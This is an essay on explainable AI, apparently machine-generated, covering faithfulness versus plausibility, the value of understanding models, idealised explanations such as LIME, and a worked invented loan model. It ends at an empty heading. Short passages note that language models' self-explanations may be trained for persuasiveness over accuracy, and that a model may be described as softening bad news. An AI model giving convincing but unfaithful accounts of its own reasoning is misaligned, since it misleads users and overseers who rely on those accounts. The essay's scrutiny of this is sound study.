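# What explaining a machine learning model's decisions achieves: understanding, control or the appearance of them

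## What an explanation of a model's decision is and what it is wanted for

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to answer the question of why a machine learning model gave a particular output. An explanation is any answer to that question, such as a set of scores, a rule, a similar past case, a diagram or a paragraph of text. Many researchers use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. What counts as a good answer depends a great deal on who is asking.

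Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend which loan applications to approve, and the model recommends against one of them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes what different people would want to know. The applicant wants the main reasons for the refusal and what they could do to reverse it. The loan officer wants to check whether the recommendation is justified, perhaps by looking at how the bank treated earlier applicants with similar records. A developer wants to know where the model is more and less confident, so they can improve it. A regulator wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law.

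An answer that suits one of these people may be worthless to another. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, argues that most explanation methods serve engineers who are debugging a system. Loan datasets contain features such as "trades with high utilization ratio", and an applicant learns little from hearing that this feature counted against them. Different people's demands can also conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formality and accountability regulators and auditors want may get in the way of the simplicity end users want. A person's purpose at the moment is a better guide to what they need than their job title. In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a doctor with a model of patient risk wants an overview of the system when first learning to use it, and the reasons for one patient's score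 when treating that patient.

### Trained models and why they are opaque

Programmers fix the predictions of a traditional rule-based program in advance. In machine learning, they specify only how the program learns to make predictions, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea*. In supervised learning, the dominant approach, the program receives past cases with the right answers (old loans, say, with a record of who repaid) and adjusts a large set of numbers, its parameters, until its predictions fit those answers. The result is a formula that turns an applicant's data into a score. A deep neural network is a formula that passes its input through many layers of simple units. Activations are the numbers these units compute along the way.

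A model's developer can print out every parameter, but the printout doesn't help very much, because a network may contain millions of interlocking variables and scientists cannot easily match the activity of its units to features that a person would recognise in the data. Beisbart and Räz, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, call a computation opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time.

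On that account, size matters at least as much as the type of model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses this point to dispute the common belief that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable while neural networks are not. Nobody can understand a linear model with enough inputs, and a compact neural network could be easier to follow. Even a weight that looks easy to read can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

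### Five kinds of explanation

One response to opacity is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation, as with a small decision tree. The calculation then serves as the explanation. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for training its credit models by logistic regression, a method that weights its inputs and adds them up.

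When nobody can follow how a model works, a separate method can produce an explanation after training, which researchers call a post hoc explanation. The best-known family of these methods, feature attribution, assigns each input feature a number meant to measure how much it contributed to one output. For an image, the numbers usually appear as a heat map over the pixels, and for a loan, they might appear as bars for income and savings. There are several competing formulas for computing these numbers.

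A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. Proponents favour such explanations because they contain nothing about the model's inner workings, so a bank could give one to a layperson without having to convey the state of millions of variables.

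Other researchers look inside a network and try to work out what its activations represent and which of its components produce a given behaviour. Many of them hope to use the result to change the network. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that edit a network's parameters to correct a behaviour, and methods that steer the network by altering its activations while it runs.

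Finally, a language model can produce its own explanation of an answer. A user can ask it why it gave that answer, and many such models write out steps of reasoning before they answer. These explanations are easy to read and take almost no effort to obtain. However, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train these models favours convincing explanations over accurate ones.

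### Understanding, inference and control

People who ask for explanations want different things from them. Some value understanding for its own sake. Lombrozo's *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* considers this position alongside the view that explanations matter because they help with prediction and control. Understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another, and a person shows it by being able to say what would happen if some part were different.

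A separate benefit of an explanation is inference, which means drawing correct conclusions from it about the model's other outputs, its errors or the world that supplied its training data. Lipton recounts a well-known case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. Someone who sees how the model uses asthma can infer that it would do harm in triage, where a low score would deprive these patients of the treatment that had kept their risk down. The model's accuracy on past records would not reveal this problem.

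A person has control if they can bring about a chosen change in how the model behaves or in what it decides about them. A developer who removes a fault has control, and so does an applicant who gets a refusal reversed. Wachter and colleagues propose three aims for explanations to the person decided about: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. The last two are forms of control, and Wachter and colleagues hold that neither requires an account of the model's internal logic. If that is right, people can have control with very little understanding. An applicant who knows that £45,000 would have been enough may get the loan without knowing how the model weighs anything else. An outside auditor, on the other hand, may understand a model thoroughly and have no power to alter it.

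If the goods are separable, one might ask what the explanation adds. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people can state each of these goals without mentioning interpretability, and should pursue them without it. Beisbart and Räz think this is too quick. They reply that understanding may be valuable in itself and may also be a useful all-purpose means, as money is in daily life. The comparison with money seems apt, but it leaves open how useful it is to understand a model in any particular case, which only tests of prediction, correction or recourse can settle.

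Some researchers who study networks' internals now ask for such tests themselves. Orgad and colleagues propose to judge interpretability work by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, with benefits outside interpretability research. They do not dismiss exploratory work. They report that even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

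In discussions of control, "manipulation" has two senses. Philosophers of causation use it to mean deliberately changing one variable in order to change or test another, which is more clearly called "intervention". A developer who alters an activation and watches the output is intervening on the network. Manipulating people, in this context, means using an explanation to change their beliefs or choices whether or not the explanation is true. A bank would be doing this if it gave refused applicants whatever reason made them least likely to complain. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats trying to make explanations convincing as a related ethical issue, because someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the decision was made, not to be persuaded that it was correct.

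The word "interpretability" also covers several different aims. Lipton observed that the usual measures of a model need only its predictions and the right answers, so anyone who also demands an interpretation must want something those measures leave out. He found five such aims in the literature: grounds to trust a model, hypotheses about causes, assurance that the model would still work in changed conditions, information useful to a human decision-maker, and decisions that are fair and ethical. He concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept". Trust is perhaps the hardest of these aims to define. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, a good enough test result supplies it without any interpretation. But trust could also mean feeling at ease with the model, and an explanation might produce that feeling while serving no other purpose.

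These aims can conflict. In Lipton's example, a hospital wins its doctors' trust with a transparent model but gives up predictive power that would have improved care. Choosing between linear models and neural networks also involves trading one kind of transparency for another. Training a linear model is well understood and provably reaches a single solution, but to match a network's accuracy the model often needs heavily engineered inputs that no longer mean much to a reader.

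Another conflict arises in credit scoring. An applicant can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before, which raises their score without changing their ability to repay. The applicant has successfully controlled the score by changing an input, but the score has become a worse predictor for the bank. Lipton advised that anyone who claims interpretability should settle on a definition, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it.

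### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that many authors had treated as one. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation seems right to the reader. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, one component of a system might make a prediction while another, trained on explanations written by people, writes a text to accompany it. The text will sound like something a person would write, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the prediction was made. A full printout of a network's parameters, by contrast, would be as faithful as possible but would not persuade a reader.

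Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are high. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's actual grounds. The judge could then rely on grounds that played no part in the prediction. Lipton had already noted a similar problem in human decisions about hiring and college admissions, which people attribute to virtues such as leadership or originality. These attributions often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

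Asking people whether an explanation is good measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with ones people have written also fails to measure faithfulness, for much the same reason. It rewards a match with what the model ought to have done, but a faithful explanation must also cover the model's mistakes.

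Jacovi and Goldberg also reject users' performance as a measure of faithfulness. They imagine a system that explains a model's answer by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users are persuaded by the more sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg grant that such a system is useful. The example is extreme, but it shows that people can draw correct inferences about a model's errors from an entirely unfaithful explanation, so an evaluation has to test faithfulness and usefulness separately.

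Researchers have therefore tested faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions underneath the tests.

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should then stay much the same when a small change to the input leaves the output alone.
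- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Erasing the parts that an explanation ranks highest should then change the output.

All of these assumptions are open to doubt. Two programs can multiply numbers by different procedures and always agree on the answer, which counts against the assumption about identical predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves decline to endorse the assumption about independent contributions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

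Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it loses information and will diverge from the model on some inputs. Critics will therefore always be able to find a counterexample to the claim that a method is perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. This seems right, but they leave the hard part, how to measure "enough", as a challenge to the field. They make no exception for models that their designers call inherently interpretable. Some researchers had considered attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight the words of its input, inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

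The same caution applies to newer methods that describe a network's internal state in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a description of a model as deciding to soften bad news. The description is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful, and the paper argues that a check counts only if it could have refuted the description.

### An invented loan model

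To compare an explanation with what really produced an output, one needs a model whose whole working is in view. The loan model below is invented. No bank uses it and its numbers come from no data. It takes an applicant's income and savings, both in thousands, and the number of missed payments, and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{income}}{10} + g(\text{savings}) - 2 \times \text{missed payments}.$$

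The model approves the loan if the score is at least 5. The function $g$ rises evenly from 0 to 3 as savings go from 0 to 20, and then falls evenly to 1 as savings go from 20 to 40:

$$g(s) = \begin{cases} 0.15\,s & \text{for } 0 \le s \le 20,\\ 3 - 0.1\,(s - 20) & \text{for } 20 < s \le 40. \end{cases}$$

The downward slope is odd because it means that once savings pass 20, saving more lowers the score. A programmer would be unlikely to write such a rule on purpose, but a trained model could well learn one from its data, as the pneumonia model learned to assign a lower risk to patients with asthma. The scoring model is otherwise simple enough for anyone to work through by hand. Methods designed for opaque models can still be applied to it, and a reader can check their results against the formula.

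The applicant has an income of 30, savings of 25 and one missed payment. Income contributes 30/10 = 3. Savings are 5 above the peak, so $g(25) = 3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. The missed payment takes off 2. The score is 3 + 2.5 − 2 = 3.5, and the model refuses the loan.

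## Whether understanding is worth having for its own sake

A reader who works through the invented loan model understands why it refuses the applicant. No bank uses the model, so this understanding will never help anyone get a loan. Philosophers who ask whether such understanding could still be worth having distinguish two kinds of value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, something has instrumental value if it brings about something else of value, as money does, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as health seems to be. Health also helps people do other things, so one thing can have both kinds.

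### Explanation as an end and as a means

Among the thinkers Lombrozo discusses, Michael Strevens treats explanation as an end in itself. He grants that prediction and control are useful, but holds that people who pursue science for its own sake want understanding. Kenneth Craik, a philosopher and psychologist writing in 1943, treated explanation as a means. He compared it to a sense organ that works across time: eyes let an animal respond to distant things, and the power to explain lets it prepare for future ones. The social psychologist Fritz Heider said that if he found sand on his desk, he would look for the reason because he could hope to control what happened there only by tracing the sand to its source, and not out of idle curiosity.

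In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim wrote that explanation is important because of its power to predict. In 1962 Hempel named curiosity as a basic motive for science, separate from the practical wish to predict and control. The second statement doesn't necessarily contradict the first, because it describes what motivates people. People may want explanations without any thought of their use, but that leaves open whether explanations with no use are worth having.

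### Pritchard's argument from achievement

Philosophers usually approach this question by comparing understanding with knowledge. In *The Value of Understanding*, Grimm (2011) argues that the fair comparison is between understanding why something happened and merely knowing what caused it, since few people would claim that understanding why a feather fell one way rather than another is worth more than any fact anyone could know. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a man learns from a reliable fire chief that faulty wiring burned down his house. He now knows the cause, but if he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, he still doesn't understand why the house burned down. Pritchard thinks we would rather understand than merely know, and he argues that we would be right to.

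1. An achievement is a success that someone owes to their own ability, where they either overcame a significant obstacle or used a significant level of skill.
2. Achievements have final value. Imagine a choice between merely succeeding at something and succeeding by way of an achievement, with no practical difference between the two. Most people would choose the achievement, and rightly.
3. Understanding is always an intellectual achievement. One person can hand another a fact, but each person has to do the work of understanding for themselves.
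4. Understanding therefore has final value.

In *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, Whiting (2012) accepts that achievements are valuable for their own sake but denies that understanding always involves an achievement. A gardener who sees slugs on his failing lettuces understands at once why they are failing. A father who watches his son knock over a glass understands why there is milk on the floor. Neither has overcome an obstacle, and the skill involved is negligible. Pritchard could count this little skill as "significant" so that these cases qualify as achievements, but then picking up a mug of tea would also qualify, which he wants to avoid. Understanding can also come from someone else's work. If the son inspects the lettuces and tells his father that slugs are eating them, the father understands why they are failing, but the son deserves most of the credit.

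Whiting has a further objection, which seems more damaging. Even if understanding always took an achievement, Pritchard would have explained only why it is good to come to understand something, not why it is good to be in that state afterwards. Climbing Everest is a great achievement, but it doesn't follow that sitting on the summit has any value. Building the world's largest rubber-band ball may be an achievement too, even if the ball itself has little value.

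The argument would also have an odd consequence for explanations of models. If the value of understanding came from achievement, readers would get less of it from explanations that were easier to follow, yet most people who design explanations try to make them easy. A researcher who spends a year analysing a network has overcome an obstacle, but a loan applicant who reads two clear sentences about a refusal has not, like the father hearing about the slugs.

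Grimm partly defends Pritchard's view that understanding is an achievement. The fire chief deserves the credit for the accuracy of the explanation about the wiring, but the listener deserves some credit for grasping it. Yet a patient enough teacher may deserve the credit even for the grasp, as when Socrates leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof in Plato's *Meno*. And if a simple grasp counts as an achievement, achievements are too common to set understanding apart.

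### Awareness, mirroring and truth

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks understanding is valuable because it involves self-awareness. She holds that people can know something without knowing that they know it, but cannot understand something without being aware that they understand it. J. D. Trout's examples count against this view, since physicians once thought they understood how black bile produces melancholy, and believers in astrology think they understand how the stars shape their lives. Grimm responds by distinguishing subjective from objective understanding. Believers in astrology have subjective understanding because they grasp a model of the world that makes sense of their experience. Objective understanding also requires the model to be accurate, which nobody can check by introspection.

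Grimm takes from Jonathan Kvanvig the proposal that subjective understanding is valuable in itself because it satisfies a natural desire to make sense of things and so brings inquiry to a proper close. Grimm objects that we want to make sense of the world as it actually is, and that a believer in astrology ought to keep looking. He still finds some genuine value in the satisfaction. This concession is uncomfortable for explanations of models, because a plausible but wholly unfaithful explanation can supply subjective understanding in full. A bank that sent refused applicants a neat but false reason would then have given them something worth having for its own sake.

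Grimm's own proposal concerns objective understanding. A student who accepts Newton's second law on a teacher's word believes something true, but a student who understands the law can also say how a change in force or mass would change the acceleration. In Grimm's terms, the second student's mind mirrors the structure of the world more deeply. Similarly, in the invented loan model, a person might have only heard that savings above 20 count against an applicant, while someone who grasps the formula can work out that this applicant would score 5.5 with no missed payment and get the loan, and that with savings of 20 and the missed payment they would score 4 and still fail. Grimm thinks this deeper mirroring is good in itself, but he concedes that this is more doubtful than the claim that people value understanding for its practical benefits.

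Other philosophers think true belief alone can account for the value of understanding. Truth monists hold that true belief is the only fundamental intellectual good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can still rank understanding highest, because a person who understands something has many connected true beliefs about it, while another person may have only one. Understanding is then more valuable than an isolated true belief, but its value is of the same kind. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa goes further and holds that knowledge and understanding always go together. On her view, anyone who knows something understands it to some extent, and understanding it better means knowing more.

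Opponents answer that a novice fire investigator could accept everything an expert says and still be unable to interpret a new fire scene. The monist can reply that a novice who cannot say what would have happened under other conditions hasn't fully taken in what the expert believes. This reply is coherent, but it makes the disputed ability part of what it means to fully believe something. Much of the remaining disagreement may be about how to use the word "belief".

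### Why explanations would feel valuable in any case

The case that understanding is valuable for its own sake depends heavily on what people say they would prefer. Lombrozo gives three reasons why people would have these preferences even if explanations were valuable only for their uses. One is that people can't see directly whether an explanation will be useful, so they have to rely on signs such as simplicity, breadth and the mention of a cause. They notice that they like explanations with these features but don't notice why the features are useful.

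The pleasure of explanation may exist to motivate hard thinking. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares it to orgasm, which rewards an act that leads to reproduction whether or not people want a child. Similarly, people who explain things for the satisfaction of it may end up with theories that help them deal with the world. But people judge their own explanations badly and tend to overestimate how well they understand things, so they are poorly placed to notice which of their explanations have been useful.

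Lombrozo adds that none of this refutes the claim that explanations also have value in themselves, but it does weaken one kind of evidence for the claim. Pritchard asks what we would prefer if practical costs and benefits were equal. If our preferences respond to signs of usefulness, they will still do so when we are told to assume that the usefulness is absent.

### What explaining does for the person who explains

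If explanation has instrumental value, experiments should be able to detect it. Lombrozo and a colleague, Williams, ran a series of experiments in which participants learned about two kinds of alien robot. They saw four examples of each kind. A fairly obvious feature sorted six of the eight robots correctly, and a subtler one sorted all eight. Some participants had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind. Others described the robots, thought aloud or studied them however they liked. The experimenters then took the examples away and tested which rules each person had found.

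Most participants found the 75% rule. Those who had explained were significantly more likely to find the 100% rule, although everyone had seen the same robots. Lombrozo's interpretation is that explaining makes people look for a pattern that covers every case, so they are less willing to settle for one with exceptions. If so, explaining should hinder learning when no pattern covers every case. In further experiments, participants prompted to explain did take longer to learn such material.

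Explaining also helps with some kinds of learning but not others. Lombrozo and Legare gave preschool children a toy in which coloured gears connected a crank to a fan. Children who had to explain the toy learned more about how it worked, for instance that the size and shape of the gears mattered. Children who only observed it for the same length of time did better on details that didn't affect how it worked, such as the colour of a gear.

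People's preference for good explanations can also lead them to a wrong answer. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, participants had to explain an alien's two symptoms, which could come from one disease or from two diseases together. Most still preferred the single disease even when they had figures showing that the pair was more likely. Their answers were consistent with first assuming that the simpler explanation had about an 80% chance of being right, then revising that estimate sensibly in light of the figures.

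These results give good support to the idea that explaining helps people learn, but they apply less directly to machine learning, because the participants produced explanations themselves, while a loan applicant or a doctor usually receives a finished one. Researchers who try to account for a network's behaviour are most like Lombrozo's participants, and they may also be the most exposed to the delay she reports. A trained model can rely on many separate regularities with nothing to unify them. Someone who insists on finding a single rule behind its outputs could take longer to see what it does, though no experiment in her review tests this.

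### Whether understanding a model is an end at all

Some philosophers doubt that understanding a machine learning model has any value of its own. One source of this doubt is Krishnan's argument that people should pursue their other goals without interpretability. For example, a lender worried about discrimination could compare how often a model approves men and women with similar records, without knowing how the model works internally. Krishnan's argument seems strong wherever the goal is practical and someone can measure it directly. But it cannot settle whether understanding is itself one of the goals, since people who want to understand the model have no other way to meet that goal.

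Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, deny that intelligibility has intrinsic value, and they say the same of accuracy. In their view, both matter only as far as they help people reach their goals, which differ from person to person. This is their reply to the argument that people can do without intelligibility if accuracy is what matters. That argument rests on the fact that the models people can follow are a subset of all models, so the best of them can never outperform the best model overall and will usually do worse.

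The people a system affects can usually change only its inputs, so they need to know which inputs make a difference, while its engineers may have to change the process inside and so need to know how it works. Zhou and Danks illustrate the difference with a system that computes $x^2 - y^2$. A person can know this, and so know how any change of input would change the output, without knowing whether the system squares both numbers and subtracts or multiplies $x - y$ by $x + y$. Someone who only supplies the inputs has no use for knowing which method the system uses.

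Zhou and Danks deny that intelligibility has value independent of what anyone wants, but their scheme leaves room for curiosity. They count anyone who wants to understand a system's inner workings as an engineer, whatever that person's job is. Someone may want this understanding for its own sake, and intelligibility would then serve a goal like any other. The dispute over final value is therefore narrower than their flat denial suggests.

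### Curiosity among researchers who study networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside neural networks, have had a similar argument about their own field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), a review, defines the field's aim as understanding those computations to accomplish concrete goals. Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now asks researchers to ground their work in a proxy task, an objective test that tracks progress towards the real goal.

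Part of the reason is that researchers easily fool themselves, and a satisfying result may be false. Even true insights are "not necessarily useful", according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team still allows exploratory projects driven by curiosity, provided that researchers eventually test what they find.

One reader replied beneath the post that nobody can identify the uses of the most important discoveries in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This defends curiosity as a means to unforeseen benefits. Another reader answered that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about. Discoveries can have unforeseen harms as well as benefits, so the first reader's argument needs a reason to expect the benefits to be larger.

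David Bau, who co-wrote the review and runs a laboratory that studies the internals of neural networks, goes further. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues that researchers should ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if there is no practical reason to answer. Bau compares his field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen had turned from fine glass to spectacles. Galileo used the same glass to build a telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary because it could show them distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar opportunity, because until now humans have been the only clear example of rational thought, and researchers can take this new example apart and inspect it.

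Galileo's story was chosen with hindsight, and it leaves out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. A commenter also pointed out that Galileo's curiosity was far from idle, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his day. Bau agreed and revised the post to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. That change makes his position easier to defend. Some questions are worth answering whether or not the answers are useful, and curiosity is valuable when it is directed at them.

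### Understanding a model that will soon be replaced

A bank may retrain its credit model every year, after which the old version makes no more decisions. Newton's laws aren't replaced like this, but that difference alone doesn't show that understanding a model lacks the value people claim for understanding nature. One of Whiting's ordinary examples of understanding is understanding why William the Conqueror invaded England. If that is worth having for its own sake, an object does not have to last to be worth understanding. Strevens describes understanding as a moment of contact with the universe, and a retired credit model was as real a part of the universe as the invasion was. The doubt is whether the model matters enough to be worth understanding for its own sake.

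Pritchard's account doesn't help with that doubt. A retired network may be just as hard to analyze as one still in use, so success would be just as much of an achievement. By the same standard, so would solving an equally hard puzzle that somebody had just made up. Grimm's mirroring also still holds after a model is replaced, since a correct account of what the old model did remains correct. However, his comparison ranks understanding a thing above merely knowing the corresponding fact about it, and both may be trivial, as with the feather.

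Truth monists can say more here, because they can hold that some truths matter more than others. How much weight last year's credit model gave to savings is a minor truth. The pneumonia model that scored asthma patients as low risk could lead someone to a more important truth, that aggressive treatment had kept those patients alive. This would still be worth knowing after the hospital had discarded the model.

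The biggest problem for anyone who values understanding only as a means is that models get replaced. Nobody needs to predict or correct a model that no longer runs, so an explanation of it can be useful only for what carries over to other cases. Lombrozo and Carey have proposed that explanations are useful because they pick out "exportable" beliefs, which apply beyond the case at hand. An explanation of a retired model would stay useful to the extent that its successors work similarly, and researchers can find that out only by examining the successors.

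Bau's defence depends on a similar condition, even though he doesn't ask that understanding be useful. He wants to know what thinking is, and a particular network interests him as a specimen. A discovery about how one network represents facts would help answer his question if it held for other networks too, even after the developer had withdrawn the first one. It would help much less if it held for that network alone. His argument seems hard to extend to the explanation of a single credit decision. The fact that the score in the invented loan model peaks at savings of 20 reveals nothing about the nature of thought, and an applicant would care about it only because of the loan.

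## Whether a simplified explanation can give real understanding

Grimm's objective understanding requires an accurate grasp of the thing understood. Anyone can grasp the invented loan model accurately because its formula fits on one line. A network with millions of parameters is too large for anyone to grasp that way, so people who want to understand one have to rely on a shorter account. There is a simple argument that the shorter account can't give them understanding at all.

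1. To understand why a model made a decision, a person must grasp a true account of how it did so.
2. Any account of a large network that a person can follow leaves out or misdescribes most of what the network computed.
3. So no account that a person can follow gives understanding of a large network's decisions.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes Babic and colleagues, who wrote about AI in health care. They held that post hoc explanations give people a false impression of understanding the model better, which they called "ersatz understanding". Hardly anyone disputes that short explanations misdescribe large networks, but most replies deny that understanding requires a wholly true account.

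### True explanations that nobody can follow

A true explanation of a network's output may not be hard to find. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that four standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation already apply to networks. On one of these, Hempel's deductive-nomological account, people explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain why the network classed one image as dense, someone would deduce the classification from every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable class.

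Hempel's inductive-statistical account uses probabilities in place of strict laws, and Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain why the network is usually right, given its training procedure and data. Of the other two accounts, one explains an event by the causal processes behind it, and the other by the parts of a mechanism and what those parts do. In a network, the parts are nodes and layers that pass signals to one another.

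None of these accounts limits an explanation's length. A conclusion can follow from ten million premises as well as from ten. Erasmus and colleagues therefore hold that extra complexity never makes a network less explainable, though it does make the explanation harder to understand. They use "interpretation" only for turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects almost all of this. Hempel required laws to be general and ruled out summaries of particular facts, but a list of weights describes a single custom-made artefact. The statistical explanation addresses why the network's outputs tend to be accurate, not why it gave this output. Páez also thinks that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because the process is mathematical. He claims that nobody could verify the list of weights, since many different settings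 of the parameters would predict equally well.

The complaint about laws seems right by Hempel's standard, but the one about verification does not. If many settings would predict equally well, the training data can't show which one a network has, but the developer can read the setting from the file. The causal talk also seems more than an analogy, since developers can intervene on a network as experimenters do to establish a cause.

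The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Páez grants that a true description of the network exists, and Erasmus and colleagues grant that such a description may not help anyone understand the network. Whether or not the full list of weights counts as an explanation, someone has to simplify it before anyone can use it, and the simplified version will be partly false.

### Models that are false in known ways

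Scientists also use accounts they know to be partly false. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume, quantity and temperature of a gas. It is based on a model in which molecules take up almost no space and never attract one another. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law seem to understand gases better. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate misdescription an idealisation.

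Fleisher borrows a more extreme example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats feed neighbours that failed to find blood that night. Biologists have used a model in which bats play a repeated game to explain how this could evolve. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes the effects of limited resources and of chance in sexual reproduction. Both affect real bats, but leaving them out makes the long-run payoff from sharing visible.

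Fleisher thinks post hoc explanations are idealised models of other models. His main example is LIME, an influential feature-attribution method. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and has the original model classify each of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original input counting for more. The weights in this sum show which features mattered. Fleisher finds that LIME offers the same benefits as idealisations in science. A person can follow the sum, the features with zero weight stand out as making little difference, and the result isolates a pattern the reader cares about from the many in the network.

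Fleisher admits that a mistaken explanation can be simple too. An idealisation must get something right, which on his account is a causal pattern. If an explanation presents income as important, changing only the income must change the output, at least for inputs like the one being explained. Physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working. A user without similar knowledge of an explanation's limits can't tell a harmless falsehood from a harmful one.

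The invented loan model shows how much depends on the range of inputs. With income and savings in thousands as before, this straight-line formula gives exactly the right score whenever savings are between 20 and 40:

$$\text{score} = 5 + \frac{\text{income}}{10} - \frac{\text{savings}}{10} - 2 \times \text{missed payments}.$$

The formula misdescribes the model by leaving out its peak at savings of 20, but it would never give a wrong answer to an applicant with savings of 25 who stayed within the range. Suppose instead that a method fitted its line to equally weighted samples spread evenly over savings from 0 to 40. The steep rise below 20 would outweigh the gentler fall above it, so the line would slope upwards by 0.025 points per thousand. This second line is as simple as the first and concerns the same features, but it gets the direction wrong for this applicant, whose score actually falls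 by 0.1 with each extra thousand.

The features set to zero can also mislead applicants. Physicists know that gas molecules interact, so they take the zero in the gas law to mean that the interaction hardly matters here. An applicant who sees no bar next to "savings" doesn't know that the explanation is simplified, and may well conclude that the model ignores savings. Fleisher's comparison works better for developers, who know how LIME produces its zeros, than for rejected applicants.

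Whether post hoc methods meet Fleisher's condition therefore depends on the method, the model and the input. He concedes that current methods often disagree about which features mattered most, and that some fail under deliberate attack. He claims only that nothing rules out success in principle, which seems right. Anyone with access to a model can change an input and see what happens, which is an advantage over biologists, who can't rerun the evolution of bats.

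### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should stop producing such explanations for high-stakes decisions and use an interpretable model from the start. In a 2019 passage that Páez quotes, she wrote that explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model completely would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong about the model on some inputs.

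The argument about matching is weaker than it looks, because an explanation can be completely faithful on the inputs that concern one person without making the original model redundant. The straight-line formula matches the loan model perfectly for savings between 20 and 40, but it could not replace the model, because other applicants have savings outside that range. Fleisher accepts that explanations of the whole model are imperfectly faithful and replies that the gas law is too. Rudin's objection still applies to anyone who gives an explanation without knowing where it fails.

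Her recommendation doesn't depend on that argument. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to use an interpretable model where it is about as accurate as a network. But many developers believe networks are significantly more accurate at tasks such as image recognition and translation.

Páez mentions a case that supports Rudin. In 2015, Letham, Rudin and colleagues built short lists of if-then rules to predict the risk of stroke. The lists performed about as well as support vector machines, a common type of opaque model, and not much worse than random forests, which combine many decision trees. The lists make the predictions themselves, so there is no separate model for a doctor to misunderstand, although Páez discusses them as examples of simplified stand-ins for opaque models.

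### Understanding that people can show in use

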